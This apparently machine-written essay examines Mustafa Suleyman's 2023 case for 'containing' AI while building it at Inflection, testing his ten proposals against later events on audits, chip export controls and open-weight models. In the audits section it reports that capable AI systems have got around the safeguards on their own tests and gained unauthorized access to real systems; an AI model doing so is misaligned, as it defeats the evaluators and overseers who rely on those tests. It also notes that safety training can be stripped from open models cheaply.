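# Mustafa Suleyman's 2023 case for containing AI, and the objection that he was building it

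## Suleyman, Inflection AI and the interviews of 2023

Mustafa Suleyman is a British entrepreneur who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2010 and the chatbot company Inflection AI in 2022. In September 2023, while running Inflection, he published *The Coming Wave*, a book calling for the "containment" of AI. He uses the word to mean the ability to monitor, curtail, control and, if need be, close down a technology, which is much broader than sealing off one AI system from the outside world. He spent that autumn promoting the book, and several interviewers also asked him about Inflection.

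Suleyman called for the containment of AI while building it, which raises the question of whether his case was credible. A charge of hypocrisy does not settle much, since a person can be right about a danger he is adding to. A narrower worry is that a founder will favour whatever kind of containment restricts his own firm least. Judging either objection requires knowing what Suleyman was building in 2023, on what scale, and which limits he had accepted. Inflection's announcements, the press coverage and Suleyman's own remarks cover most of this, though they disagree on some points.

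### From DeepMind to Inflection

Suleyman dropped out of Oxford, where he was reading philosophy, to help start a telephone counselling service for young Muslims, and later worked on human rights policy for the Mayor of London. He told the Economic Club of New York (2023) that he turned to technology because of the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, where he worked as a negotiator and watched the talks fail. He concluded that people would have to solve the problem through invention because negotiation was not going to solve it. His later proposals nonetheless include international treaties. He founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis, a childhood friend, and Shane Legg. Google bought it in 2014. Suleyman ran DeepMind's applied work until 2019, then moved to Google itself as a vice president for AI products and AI policy.

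Of Suleyman's work in those years, his effort to put DeepMind under some outside check bears most on containment. He described it to Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers tackling global problems. DeepMind's founders made an ethics and safety board a condition of the sale to Google. Later they tried to turn DeepMind into what he called a "global interest company", with a charter that would oblige it to consider everyone with a stake in its decisions. He also spent two years working on an external ethics board for Google. Its nine members could not block a technology and would see only what the company chose to show them.

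Even that modest board lasted only about a week. Google had appointed the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and campaigners objected to her past remarks on gay and transgender people. Three members resigned, then she did, and Google abandoned the project. Its parent company, Alphabet, also grew alarmed about the global interest company. This is Suleyman's own account, and it favours his side. Still, the experience gives him some standing to argue that companies will not restrain themselves on their own. He had also seen at first hand how little a founder's intentions count once somebody else owns the firm, and his next company needed a very large amount of outside money.

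### Money and chips

Suleyman left Google in January 2022 for Greylock, a venture capital firm. Within months he had started Inflection with Karén Simonyan, a former DeepMind researcher who became its chief scientist, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a partner at Greylock.

Inflection raised $225 million in a first round in 2022 from backers including Microsoft, Bill Gates, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Hassabis, who was still running DeepMind. On 29 June 2023 Inflection AI (2023) announced another $1.3 billion, with the chipmaker Nvidia as a new investor, bringing the total to $1.525 billion. Shin and Kahn (2023) reported the same $1.3 billion that day in *Bill Gates, along with Eric Schmidt and Nvidia, just minted another A.I*. Not all of it was cash. BNN Bloomberg noted that Inflection did not disclose how much of the round came in other forms, such as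 credits for AI technology. Silicon UK's *Microsoft-Backed Chatbot Maker Inflection AI Raises $1.3bn* reported that the investment combined cash with cloud computing credit and, citing one unnamed person, that it valued the company at about $4 billion.

Inflection was working with Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave to assemble a cluster of 22,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip for training AI models. Inflection described it as the largest AI cluster in the world and rated it at 22 exaFLOPS, or 22 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations per second at 16-bit precision. That is 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, about the H100's rated maximum, so the figure is an upper limit rather than a measured speed.

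In September 2023 most of this machine was not yet running. Suleyman told Wiblin that 6,000 H100s were in operation, that Inflection was adding 1,000 to 2,000 a month, and that all 22,000 would be working by December. These numbers are inconsistent, since four months at the faster rate would bring the total to only 14,000. Either he expected a large delivery late in the year or he was speaking loosely. The figure of 22,000 that often appears in descriptions of Inflection was still a plan when the book came out.

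Suleyman's plans for the chips matter more than the exact count. He told 80,000 Hours that Inflection was already training models bigger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, and that within 18 months its models would be 100 times larger than the most capable models at the time of the interview. In October he told the Economic Club of New York that Inflection would beat GPT-4 on every benchmark by the end of the year and would "produce a GPT5 sometime in the spring". A chief executive's forecasts carry little weight as predictions, but these are clear evidence of what he intended to build. Inflection, a company of 40 people, planned to train some of the most powerful AI models in the world, and the White House considered it important enough to be one of the seven firms that signed its voluntary safety commitments in July 2023.

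### A public benefit corporation

Suleyman often pointed to Inflection's legal form as a sign of its intentions. It was a public benefit corporation, an American type of company that pursues a stated public purpose alongside profit. In an interview that Greylock published on 10 May 2023, Hoffman said that directors of an ordinary company must act in the interest of shareholders, though they have some latitude over whether to consider short-term or long-term shareholders. Suleyman said that directors of a public benefit corporation have a fiduciary obligation, a legal duty owed by people who manage something for others, to balance the stockholders' financial needs against the interests of users and society.

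Hoffman used weaker wording, speaking of what the form "allows you to do" in keeping to a mission. A permission protects directors who already meant to be careful, but it does not bind the others as a duty would. Suleyman told the Economic Club that the duty extended even to people who never used the product, but in the same answer he called returns to shareholders "still our number one priority". Some weeks earlier he had told Wiblin, whose listeners worry about AI catastrophe, that Inflection had made "safety and behaviour alignment our number one priority". Although he was talking to Wiblin about how the company had trained its chatbot and to the Economic Club about corporate law, he told neither audience which priority would come first if the two conflicted.

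Suleyman called the arrangement experimental and said that it did not solve all the problems. The arrangement itself does not limit the size of a model, require a test before release or give an outsider the power to halt a training run. It is evidence of the company's intentions, but fairly weak evidence that anything would stop the company if those intentions changed.

### Pi

Inflection's released product was much tamer than its training plans. Pi, short for "personal intelligence", came out on 2 May 2023 as a chatbot for supportive conversation. Kahn (2023), in *DeepMind cofounder’s new A.I. chatbot is a good listener*, described a demonstration in which he mentioned a pressing deadline. Pi expressed sympathy, asked about the deadline and offered to help him think through how to meet it. Suleyman stressed that Pi would not write code, school essays or marketing strategies. He presented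 these limits as a safety feature: "because we've not designed it for generality, it's more constrained".

Several other choices followed the same reasoning. Inflection trained Pi to keep its answers short, partly to reduce the chance that it would produce something creepy or unsuitable. Pi turned away romantic conversation politely but firmly. It told users who treated it as a therapist that it was not one, and suggested professional help if someone seemed at risk of self-harm. It could also remember at least 100 turns of dialogue after a user logged out and came back, whereas ChatGPT then started each session afresh.

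Inflection trained Pi by the usual method for chatbots of the period. Suleyman told Greylock that people, and sometimes other versions of the AI, wrote good and bad replies to the same question. Pi then learned the behaviour the company wanted from tens of thousands, and in some cases millions, of side-by-side comparisons of these replies. He told Wiblin that Pi resisted every known "jailbreak", a prompt that tricks a chatbot into breaking its rules. As support, he invited listeners to send him one that worked. He was franker about accuracy, admitting to Greylock that Pi often misremembered things and got facts wrong.

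Pi was free in 2023, but Suleyman wanted people eventually to pay for it. He argued that whoever pays for a service shapes it, and he compared a personal AI to a lawyer, whom no sensible client would let someone else pay. Pi did not yet meet that standard, because investors were still paying for it.

How far Pi's limits count as containment in practice depends on whether they were meant to last. Some were settled choices about the product, such as the refusal of romance, but others reflected its stage of development. Suleyman told Kahn that carrying out tasks, as a kind of personal "Chief of Staff", was a second phase. He described to Greylock a Pi that would haggle with an airline's AI over a delayed flight and book the hotel. By October he was telling the Economic Club that a personal AI would ultimately make commercial agreements for its owner, and that models would start to make calls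 and send emails within two years, though "Pi can't do any actions yet". He also maintained that Inflection was not working on autonomy, by which he meant systems that set their own goals and act without human oversight. These predictions are compatible with that denial, because an assistant could sign contracts on instruction without being autonomous in his sense, but Inflection alone would decide where following instructions ended and autonomy began.

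A second limit looks less firm. In September Suleyman told Wiblin that Inflection did not offer its model through an API, an interface that lets other companies build on it, and he gave this as one way the firm tried not to contribute to harm. In May he had told Greylock that an API would be part of the launch and that he was "very excited" to share the models with other developers. The company may have changed its mind, or the API may just have been delayed.

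The limits also applied only to the product and did not restrict the size of the underlying models. In September 2023 Pi ran on one of Inflection's smaller models, and Suleyman said a much larger one would soon replace it. People who found Pi harmless or even a little dull that autumn therefore learned little from it about what the company was working towards.

### The book and the interviews

Suleyman published *The Coming Wave: Technology, Power, and the 21st Century's Greatest Dilemma*, written with Michael Bhaskar, in September 2023. The wave is AI, synthetic biology (the engineering of living things) and the technologies that draw on both. The dilemma is that either having these technologies or going without them could end in catastrophe or dystopia. Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that the technologies will spread by default but that societies must still find a way to contain them, and they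 propose ten steps towards doing so. When the Economic Club's president introduced Suleyman, she read out a line of praise for the book from Gates but did not mention that he had helped to lead Inflection's funding round.

Suleyman also discussed his argument in five interviews. The earliest, *Can We Contain Artificial Intelligence?* (Harris, 2023), came out on 28 August, just before the book. In it, he and the writer and podcaster Sam Harris covered the history of DeepMind, the containment problem, open-source models, Inflection and regulatory capture, in which companies come to control the rules meant for them. Wiblin's interview for 80,000 Hours followed on 1 September. It lasted only an hour, and Wiblin used part of it to ask whether Inflection was speeding up the race that Suleyman feared, a question listeners kept sending in.

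On 5 September Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor and former US assistant attorney general, interviewed him for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The interview, *The Coming Wave* (Goldsmith and Suleyman, 2023), focused on AI and on what governments and firms could realistically do about its dangers. The theme of *Mustafa Suleyman Says We Need to Contain AI* (Center for Humane Technology, 2023), released on 28 September, was that reaping the benefits of AI would partly mean refusing some forms of progress. At the last of the five, the Economic Club event of 12 October, the moderator, Marie-Josée Kravis, asked whether such a widely available technology could be contained at all, and whether competing companies could realistically spend a fifth of their research budgets on safety.

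Suleyman openly chose his emphasis to suit his audience. He told Wiblin that national security officials responded to talk of misuse, meaning harm by people who use AI for bad ends, and that the "obsession with superintelligence" had put policymakers off. At the end of the interview, Wiblin asked whether misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, was also urgent. Suleyman immediately agreed, saying that he had been talking about tactics and that the field needed ten times as many people working on the problem. His relative public silence about runaway AI is therefore poor evidence that he thought it unimportant, although he did put that danger about a decade away.

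*Hard Fork*, the New York Times technology podcast, is not on the list. Winamp's episode listing for the show runs from its start in September 2022 to 2 February 2024 and includes no interview with Suleyman. The closest match is the episode of 21 July 2023, in which the hosts, Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, talked to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, about why building AI safely is so difficult. The show ran until September 2026, when Newton (2026) wrote its farewell in *What was Hard Fork?*

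## Why he thought AI would spread and must still be contained

The first chapter of *The Coming Wave* is titled "Containment Is Not Possible", and the thirteenth is titled "Containment Must Be Possible". Between the two, Suleyman and Bhaskar argue roughly as follows.

1. Useful technologies get cheaper and easier to use, and so they spread.
2. AI and synthetic biology share four features that make them harder to control than earlier technologies.
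3. The incentives to build them are too strong for anyone to stop.
4. If they spread without control, they will put so much power into so many hands that states may fail.
5. The surveillance that could prevent this would be a disaster of its own, and so would giving the technologies up.
6. Societies must therefore find a narrow path between openness and closure, and containment is the means of staying on it.

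### Spread, features and incentives

Suleyman and Bhaskar call technology's tendency to spread a "seemingly immutable law" that holds for "almost every foundational technology ever invented". *Containment for AI* (Suleyman, 2024), an essay restating the argument, gives two examples. Europe had one printing press in the 1440s, Gutenberg's in Mainz, and around 1,000 of them 50 years later. Carl Benz had sold only 69 cars eight years after he invented the first practical automobile, but a little over a century later there were more than two billion internal combustion engines. AI was already getting cheaper, as those technologies had. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and that by 2023 developers were getting similar abilities from models with 1.5 or 2 billion.

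The word "foundational" weakens this law. A technology counts as foundational because it has spread and changed the world, so the list would exclude any technology that people had successfully held back. The examples show how widely successful technologies spread, but not that every useful technology must spread. Suleyman also dropped the "almost" in the 2024 essay, so that the law covers every foundational technology.

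Suleyman offers the four features to explain why he expects this wave to be harder to manage than earlier ones. Asymmetry means that a small group can have a disproportionately large effect. In the book's example, as retold by the study-guide publisher SuperSummary, a band of Ukrainian programmers, drone hobbyists and soldiers fitted drones with small explosives in 2022, destroyed vehicles and a supply base, and forced Russian troops to retreat. Hyper-evolution means that the technology improves faster than institutions can adjust. By Suleyman's figures, the computation used to train large AI models grew a billionfold in a decade.

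Omni-use means one technology serves a huge range of purposes, good and bad. A language model that helps chemists discover drugs may also coach someone who wants to make a weapon, and banning the model would block both uses. Autonomy means a system can act without a person approving each step. *AI's Wave*, a 2024 critical review by Mitcham and Fuchs, quotes the book's example of AI systems "conducting their own R&D cycles". The features matter mostly in combination, since electricity was as general as AI but nobody worried that it would start to improve itself.

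The incentives Suleyman and Bhaskar name are competition between countries, the prospect of enormous profits, and a research culture that rewards open publication. They conclude that scores of governments, companies and other groups will race ahead whatever regulators do. The argument is persuasive about why any one of them would be unlikely to stop alone. But Suleyman and Bhaskar write that it is hard to see states or corporations giving up such powers "unilaterally", which leaves open whether they might do so together.

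### The dilemma and the narrow path

The fourth premise concerns the nation-state. Citizens grant the state a monopoly on force and expect it to keep order and provide public services in return. Suleyman and Bhaskar call this exchange the grand bargain, and they expect new forms of violence, floods of misinformation, job losses and catastrophic accidents to strain it. Some governments would respond by watching everyone all the time. Others might try to ban the technologies, but Suleyman and Bhaskar think that bans are unlikely to hold and that stagnant societies tend to collapse because they lose the ability to solve new problems. The dilemma in the book's subtitle is the choice among these outcomes.

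The narrow path runs between these outcomes, and Suleyman thought the chance of staying on it would shrink as the technologies got cheaper and more powerful.

This reasoning skips a step. Suleyman and Bhaskar concede that the likelihood of each catastrophe "may be small", but a page later they write that powerful technology leads to catastrophe or dystopia "sooner or later". A 1 per cent yearly risk does add up to about 63 per cent over a century, but only if the yearly risk never falls, and societies often make a technology safer after its first accidents. Brad Worley, a US Air Force captain who reviewed the book for Air University, similarly thinks it overstates the threat and leaves out gradual adaptation, which could lead to an outcome other than the worst case.

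Suleyman anticipated this objection and attributes it to "pessimism aversion", the tendency, especially among elites, to avoid frightening conclusions. He recalls a seminar shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic at which a professor argued that a single person could probably already kill a billion people with an engineered pathogen. The uncomfortable audience looked for reasons why it could not be true, then went out to dinner. Suleyman did the same, and he criticizes himself as much as the others. The story explains well why people might dismiss a real danger, but it is not evidence that the danger is real. Someone who doubts the forecast on its merits could fairly resent having that doubt attributed to fear.

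### From "not possible" to "must be possible"

Suleyman ends the first chapter by admitting that containment is not, "on the face of it", possible, and pleading that "for all our sakes" it must be. Even a reader who accepts every premise still needs a reason to believe that it is possible. Needing containment is no evidence that it can be achieved, just as a patient's need for a cure doesn't show that one exists.

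Suleyman acknowledged the tension. When Lily Jamali asked him in Marketplace's *It's imperative* (2023) whether he was arguing for containment while also making the case that it was, to some extent, impossible, he replied, "Yes, exactly." He is even franker in the book, where he writes that there is "compelling evidence that containment is not possible", but "temperamentally I remain an optimist". A September 2023 review on GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors the forum LessWrong, picks out this sentence as the best summary of the book's confusing impressions. He is honest that his optimism comes from temperament, but that gives other people no reason to share it.

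Suleyman has little historical support for the idea that technology can be contained. P2P Foundation's *Technological Containment*, a wiki page that paraphrases the book, lists attempts to restrain the printing press, the crossbow and the flying shuttle, a device that sped up weaving. It also lists Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns and China under the Qianlong emperor, which resisted foreign technology in general. None of these efforts lasted. Worley, who cites the Ottoman Empire's failed restrictions on printing, says that Suleyman's use of such stories undermines the cause he wants readers to join.

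The best reply to Worley is that in most of these cases, one ruler or one trade resisted something that its neighbours went on using. They show that refusing alone tends to fail, which is a reason to act jointly rather than give up. A better test would be a technology that many countries restrained together, and nuclear weapons are the obvious candidate. No state has used them in war since 1945, and arsenals are far below their 1980s peak. Suleyman calls them only "a very partial and uneasy exception", because thousands of warheads remain and the record of accidents and close calls is alarming.

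Suleyman told Marketplace that the number of nuclear powers had fallen from 11 to seven. The usual count is nine, but his explanation of why there are so few is sounder. Nuclear weapons are expensive and complicated, and they depend on dangerous materials that inspectors can track. AI software is cheap and easy to copy. If those obstacles are why restraint worked, then the best precedent for containment is weak evidence that AI can be contained.

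In the passage from his book that Rowe (2025) published in *From the Page*, Suleyman mentions CFCs, the refrigerator chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, as an example of harm that inventors never intended. Governments later phased CFCs out under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. This is one of the clearest cases of successful containment, but it helped that fairly few companies made the chemicals and that substitutes were available. Nobody has a substitute for advanced AI that keeps the benefits without the dangerous abilities.

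Mitcham and Fuchs are harsher than Worley. They calculate that three-quarters of the book supports the "not possible" thesis, and find something "deeply naive and unrealistic" in many of the ten proposals that follow. They ask whether any conceivable nation or international body could detect and prevent dangerous AI development everywhere, and suggest that Suleyman may himself suffer from pessimism aversion. They add that historians of technology would find the image of waves too simple.

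Suleyman has a partial answer to the question about detection, though he gave it while making a different point. He told Marketplace that only about 20 organisations could train really powerful models in 2023, and that 200 million people might be able to within a decade. Watching 20 organisations is manageable. He also told 80,000 Hours that open-source models would stay two to three years behind the most advanced ones for at least the next five years. On those numbers, AI in 2023 had more in common with nuclear technology than he allowed, and governments could feasibly contain the most capable models for some years, though not indefinitely.

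Khooshabeh and Underwood, who reviewed the book for the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly* in January 2025, think that Suleyman is right about the problem but wrong to look to the nation-state for the solution, since no single state can contain what almost anyone can use. They read him charitably as meaning that containment should be international, which would require states to surrender some of their power. His plan does extend to treaties. Still, they have found a real strain in his argument, because he relies on the nation-state to control technologies that he expects to weaken it.

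Much of the trouble comes from Suleyman's use of "containment" in two senses. The full sense includes the ability to shut a technology down at any stage, and almost all the history in the book suggests that societies cannot do this once a technology is useful and widespread. At other times Suleyman asks for much less. In the passage that Rowe published, he writes that if technology's unintended effects cannot be eliminated, they "might be curtailed", and in the 2024 essay he says the aim is to keep AI safe and controlled, without stopping it. Governments have slowed the spread of technologies and limited their damage before. The book makes a decent case that this weaker kind of containment is possible for a time, and a strong case that it would be useful. It does not show that the full kind can be achieved, and Suleyman and Bhaskar more or less admit this when they write that "right now no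 one has such a plan".

### Misuse first, autonomy later

How long the weaker kind of containment would have to last depends on which danger it is for. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin suggested to Suleyman that misuse was an imminent problem, while AI running out of human control was ten or more years away. Suleyman agreed and called this "the key distinction between misuse and autonomy". He said "10 years" stood for the medium term, because he could only forecast in blocks of short, medium and very far out, with the last starting at 20 years. He also gave a "nontrivial percentage" to some kind of existential threat within the decade, which is a good deal more worried than his public emphasis on misuse would suggest.

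He named two capabilities that could make the danger arrive sooner. One was autonomy by default, where developers deliberately design a system to choose its own goals and tools. The other was recursive self-improvement, where a model updates its own code and retrains itself on new data. He saw these as signs that the world was heading towards a greater threat, but did not think either would necessarily be catastrophic when it first appeared.

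The dangers of misuse and autonomy are harder to separate than they sound. Suleyman told Marketplace that once millions of people could train powerful models, somebody would take the risk of tinkering with one that improved itself. That person might mean no harm, so this would not be misuse, but it would still result from the spread of the technology. Limiting access is therefore a precaution against both.

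Oddly, then, the book says little about the two capabilities. The GreaterWrong review counts one sentence advising against them, and complains that Suleyman never considers whether some rules would be easier to enforce than others. This fair criticism points to a gap in the main argument, because banning one dangerous design would require far less of governments than holding back AI as a whole, and might succeed where general containment failed.

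### The million-dollar test

Suleyman expected a different milestone much sooner. In his July 2023 essay *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, he proposed judging AI by what it could do rather than by whether it could pass for human in conversation, as Alan Turing's 1950 test did. The AI would get $100,000 and be told to turn it into $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. It would have to research and design a product, find a manufacturer, negotiate the contracts and run the marketing. A person could still approve certain steps, open the bank account and sign the documents.

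A system that passed the test would count as artificial capable intelligence (ACI), his term for AI that can carry out many complex tasks but is not yet fully general. He thought this "could be as little as two years away". The book made a bolder forecast, quoted in the GreaterWrong review, that an AI would pass with a few minor human interventions "within the next year" and probably with no help in three to five years.

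Wiblin suggested that Suleyman's forecast of an AI able to run a business within two years conflicted with his view that nobody would need to slow development for about ten. Suleyman replied that the two-year forecast allowed for human oversight, and that a model could be open to misuse long before it was dangerous in itself. This partly answers the objection, but in the July essay he had written that there should be a conversation and "likely, a pause" before anyone released such a system. So he did expect that releases, though not research, would need to be held back within a couple of years.

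The first deadlines passed without any sign that an AI had made a million dollars. In June 2025, just before the two years were up, Anthropic described an experiment in which its model Claude had run a small shop in the company's office for about a month, choosing the stock and setting the prices. The shop lost money. By December 2025 Anthropic was reporting that newer models with better tools had largely ended the losses. That was progress, but still far from a tenfold return. The same month, Suleyman told Bloomberg (2025) that people would "highly likely" be able to buy their Christmas presents through an autonomous agent a year later. That he presented this as a forecast suggests he did not think an AI could already run the shop.

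His longer forecasts may have erred in the other direction. The book predicted human-level performance "across a very wide range of tasks" within three years, which looks roughly right, though a prediction worded so loosely would be hard to prove wrong. The decade he allowed before autonomy became a serious danger may prove too long, judging by his own change of plans. In 2023 he told 80,000 Hours that Inflection was not trying to build a superintelligence, meaning AI that goes beyond human abilities. When he gave the Bloomberg interview a little over two years later, he had just unveiled a Superintelligence Team at Microsoft.

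Suleyman's new employer explains part of the change, and announcing a team doesn't prove that the goal is near. Still, his ten years had been a rough guess, which he said progress on autonomy or self-improvement would shorten. The shopping agents he was forecasting in 2025 would also act far more independently than Pi, which could take no actions in 2023.

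## The ten steps he proposed and how far they have been taken

In chapter 14 of *The Coming Wave*, "Ten Steps Toward Containment", Suleyman and Bhaskar try to write the plan they say nobody has. The first steps concern the engineers who build the technology. Later steps involve wider groups of people, and the ninth involves the general public.

| Step | What it asks for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
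| 1. Technical safety | Engineering that limits harm and keeps people in control | An "Apollo programme" for AI safety; an off switch |
| 2. Audits | Outside checks on what developers have built | Deliberate attacks on a model to find its faults |
| 3. Choke points | Ways to slow development and buy time | Limits on advanced chips |
| 4. Makers | Developers who build in controls from the start | Critics who work on the technology themselves |
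| 5. Businesses | Companies whose incentives favour containment | Legal forms that join profit to a social purpose |
| 6. Governments | States that can build technology as well as regulate it | Licences for advanced AI; a tax on automation |
| 7. Alliances | Laws and programmes that match across borders | A treaty on the nuclear model; an AI Audit Authority |
| 8. Culture | Quick and open sharing of failures | More caution among engineers |
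| 9. Movements | Public pressure on everyone above | Popular campaigns |
| 10. Coherence | Nine steps that reinforce one another | None; this step is about the other nine |

Suleyman holds that no step is enough alone. Slowing the sale of chips helps only if safety researchers use the extra time. Auditors need a law that gives them access, but a strict law in one country may send developers to another. A treaty could fix that, but its members would need auditors to tell them who was cheating. A gap in one step therefore weakens several others, which makes the plan more fragile than it looks as a list of ten. The work would also never end, since Suleyman and Bhaskar expect societies to have to walk the narrow path for good.

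Mitcham and Fuchs call the policy proposals the most provocative and problematic part of the book. The proposals for audits, chip controls, regulation and treaties are specific enough to check against events up to December 2026, but others, such as a change of culture, are too vague.

### Audits

Suleyman was unsure who should do the auditing. He told 80,000 Hours that he had supported giving academics access to AI companies so that they could attack models to find faults and check their size and capabilities. But a doctoral student who learns one company's secrets may soon take a job with a competitor. After talking to Jen Easterly, then head of the US cybersecurity agency, he had come to prefer penetration testers, consultants companies hire to break into their own systems. They often have security clearance and would lose business if they leaked secrets, but they could state publicly whether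 a company met a standard.

This solves the problem of leaks, but a consultant whom the developer pays can lose business by giving the developer a failing assessment. Credit-rating agencies were in that position before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that issued risky bonds also paid for the ratings.

Governments have since taken on some of the work. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) both test leading models and publish results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), for example, covers an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. Z.ai, a Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI, had released it on 16 June. CAISI judged its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December, and its performance on safeguards and security mixed. This is the kind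 of audit Suleyman wanted, but it came out on 8 July, three weeks after the release, when the model could no longer be recalled.

An audit can help contain AI only if it comes early enough for someone to act on it. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission called on companies to adopt mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who get enough access to judge the risks (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*). Their call suggests that such testing is not yet normal practice. Neither the United States nor China is among the 20 countries.

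They also mention that capable AI systems have recently got around the safeguards on their own tests and gained access to real systems without permission, a difficulty Suleyman did not raise in 2023. The auditors he had in mind would have examined chatbots, but an auditor of an AI agent has to make sure the agent cannot tamper with the test.

### Chip export controls

Choke points exist because few companies can make the best AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch firm ASML. In October 2022 the US government used these choke points to bar sales of the most powerful chips to China, a move Suleyman described to 80,000 Hours as "a declaration of economic war". To stay within the rules, Nvidia then made the H800 for Chinese customers, a version of its H100 with slower connections between chips.

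Suleyman guessed that the H800 slowed Chinese developers by 30 to 50 per cent. He did not think this held them back much, because they could "just buy 50% more of them". Buying 50 per cent more chips would offset a slowdown of up to a third, which covers only the lower part of his range. If each chip loses a share *s* of its speed, a developer needs 1/(1 − *s*) times as many chips to do the same work in the same time.

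| Loss of speed per chip | Chips needed, relative to H100s | Speed with 50% more chips, relative to H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43 | 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05 |
| 33.3% | 1 / 0.667 = 1.5 | 1.5 × 0.667 = 1.00 |
| 50% | 1 / 0.5 = 2 | 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 |

To match the 22,000 H100s that Inflection was planning, a Chinese company would have needed about 31,400 H800s if they were 30 per cent slower, the low end of his guess, and 44,000 if they were 50 per cent slower, the high end. His remedy of buying 50 per cent more chips would have given it 33,000, enough only near the low end. He may have meant instead that training would take 30 to 50 per cent longer, in which case 50 per cent more chips would be enough across the whole range. Both calculations assume that extra chips add their full speed, which is optimistic because the H800's weakness was in the connections between chips.

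On either reading, he was probably right that the H800 rules raised costs but didn't create a barrier, since a rich company can buy twice as many chips if the seller has them. Suleyman expected the real obstacle to be the next generation of chips, which he said the United States would flatly deny to China.

The US government at first went further than that and banned the H800 itself in October 2023. It later relaxed its position, and in December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a stronger relative of the H100, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue. He kept the newer Blackwell chips off the list, so Suleyman's forecast about the next generation had held up to then. But the H200 decision showed that a government can reopen a choke point for money after closing it for security reasons.

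Chips are also only one of the things a developer needs. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect American frontier models' answers and copy their abilities. Training on a stronger model's answers can save a lot of computation, and export controls on hardware don't prevent it. The committees have a political interest in stressing theft over Chinese skill, though they cite federal investigations for the claim. They also point to state subsidies for computing.

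Z.ai itself is on the Entity List, the US government's register of foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply. It has still produced models that trail the best American ones by months. Without the controls the gap might have been smaller or might not have existed, and there is no way to test this. But any delay the controls have caused is much shorter than the book's plan seems to need.

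### The dispute over open-weight models

Auditors and chip regulators can do little about a model once its developer has published the weights. Suleyman was less opposed to such releases than many of his critics supposed. He told 80,000 Hours that Meta's Llama 2, the leading open-weight model of summer 2023, had not materially increased the risk of catastrophe, and that it was "actually good" that such models were available. But he worried that if developers kept releasing every new generation, small groups and perhaps individuals would end up with "state-like powers".

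He had earlier called this the problem of "naive open source" in 20 years' time. In the interview, though, he said he meant models 100 to 10,000 times larger than those of 2023. Inflection planned to reach the bottom of that range within 18 months, and he expected models 1,000 times larger within three years. By his own figures, the models he was worried about would start to appear by early 2025, and those 1,000 times larger would follow by about the autumn of 2026.

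Supporters of open source were angry at the proposal to restrict it, and Suleyman gave a fair account of why. Open models are cheap, anyone can experiment with them, and open research had driven much of the field's progress. Supporters also disliked hearing the argument from a man who had raised more than a billion dollars for a closed competitor, a conflict of interest he admitted. One critic told him that restricting open source was like trying to stop the rain by catching it in your hands. Suleyman called this "a very good rebuttal" but said the conversation was still necessary.

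Suleyman himself made some of the better arguments for open models. He said that much dangerous knowledge is already on the web, so the right question is what new risk a model adds. He also thought that letting the public play with open models had done more than years of theorising about superintelligence to persuade people that AI mattered.

The two main replies to Suleyman are that the harm is small and that restriction is futile. The first looks weaker than it did in 2023, and the second looks stronger.

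In August 2026 Z.ai warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai then released all 320 billion parameters under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security exploits.

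The House Homeland Security Committee says an American developer found Z.ai's newest model about as good at building complete cyberattacks as Mythos Preview, an American model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee also cites public reports that an attacker breached several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October using an open-source Chinese tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. These breaches are far from state-like power, but they are real misuse of the kind that Llama 2's defenders could still treat as hypothetical.

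Two of Suleyman's reassurances about control have failed. He had expected open models to stay two to three years behind the frontier until at least 2028. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the research group Epoch AI reached a similar figure for GLM-5.3 using its own index. Those figures cover only cybersecurity, but CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 implies an overall gap of about six months.

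Suleyman also told Wiblin that stripping a model of its safety training was "pretty hard" and needed real expertise. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that it costs a few thousand dollars in computing. If the committee is right, an open model's safeguards will stop few people other than casual users.

American companies have been adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, as companies that have used the models for work such as customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The committees found much of this use hard to track, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without saying where it came from. That is a serious problem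 for containment in Suleyman's sense, which starts with the ability to monitor a technology.

The committees' chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to have companies list the AI components in their products. They also want the United States to build its own open-weight models. A bill that Congress advanced in September has the same aim, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Promoting open-weight models is nearly the reverse of what Suleyman proposed, since he wanted fewer of the most powerful models in the open.

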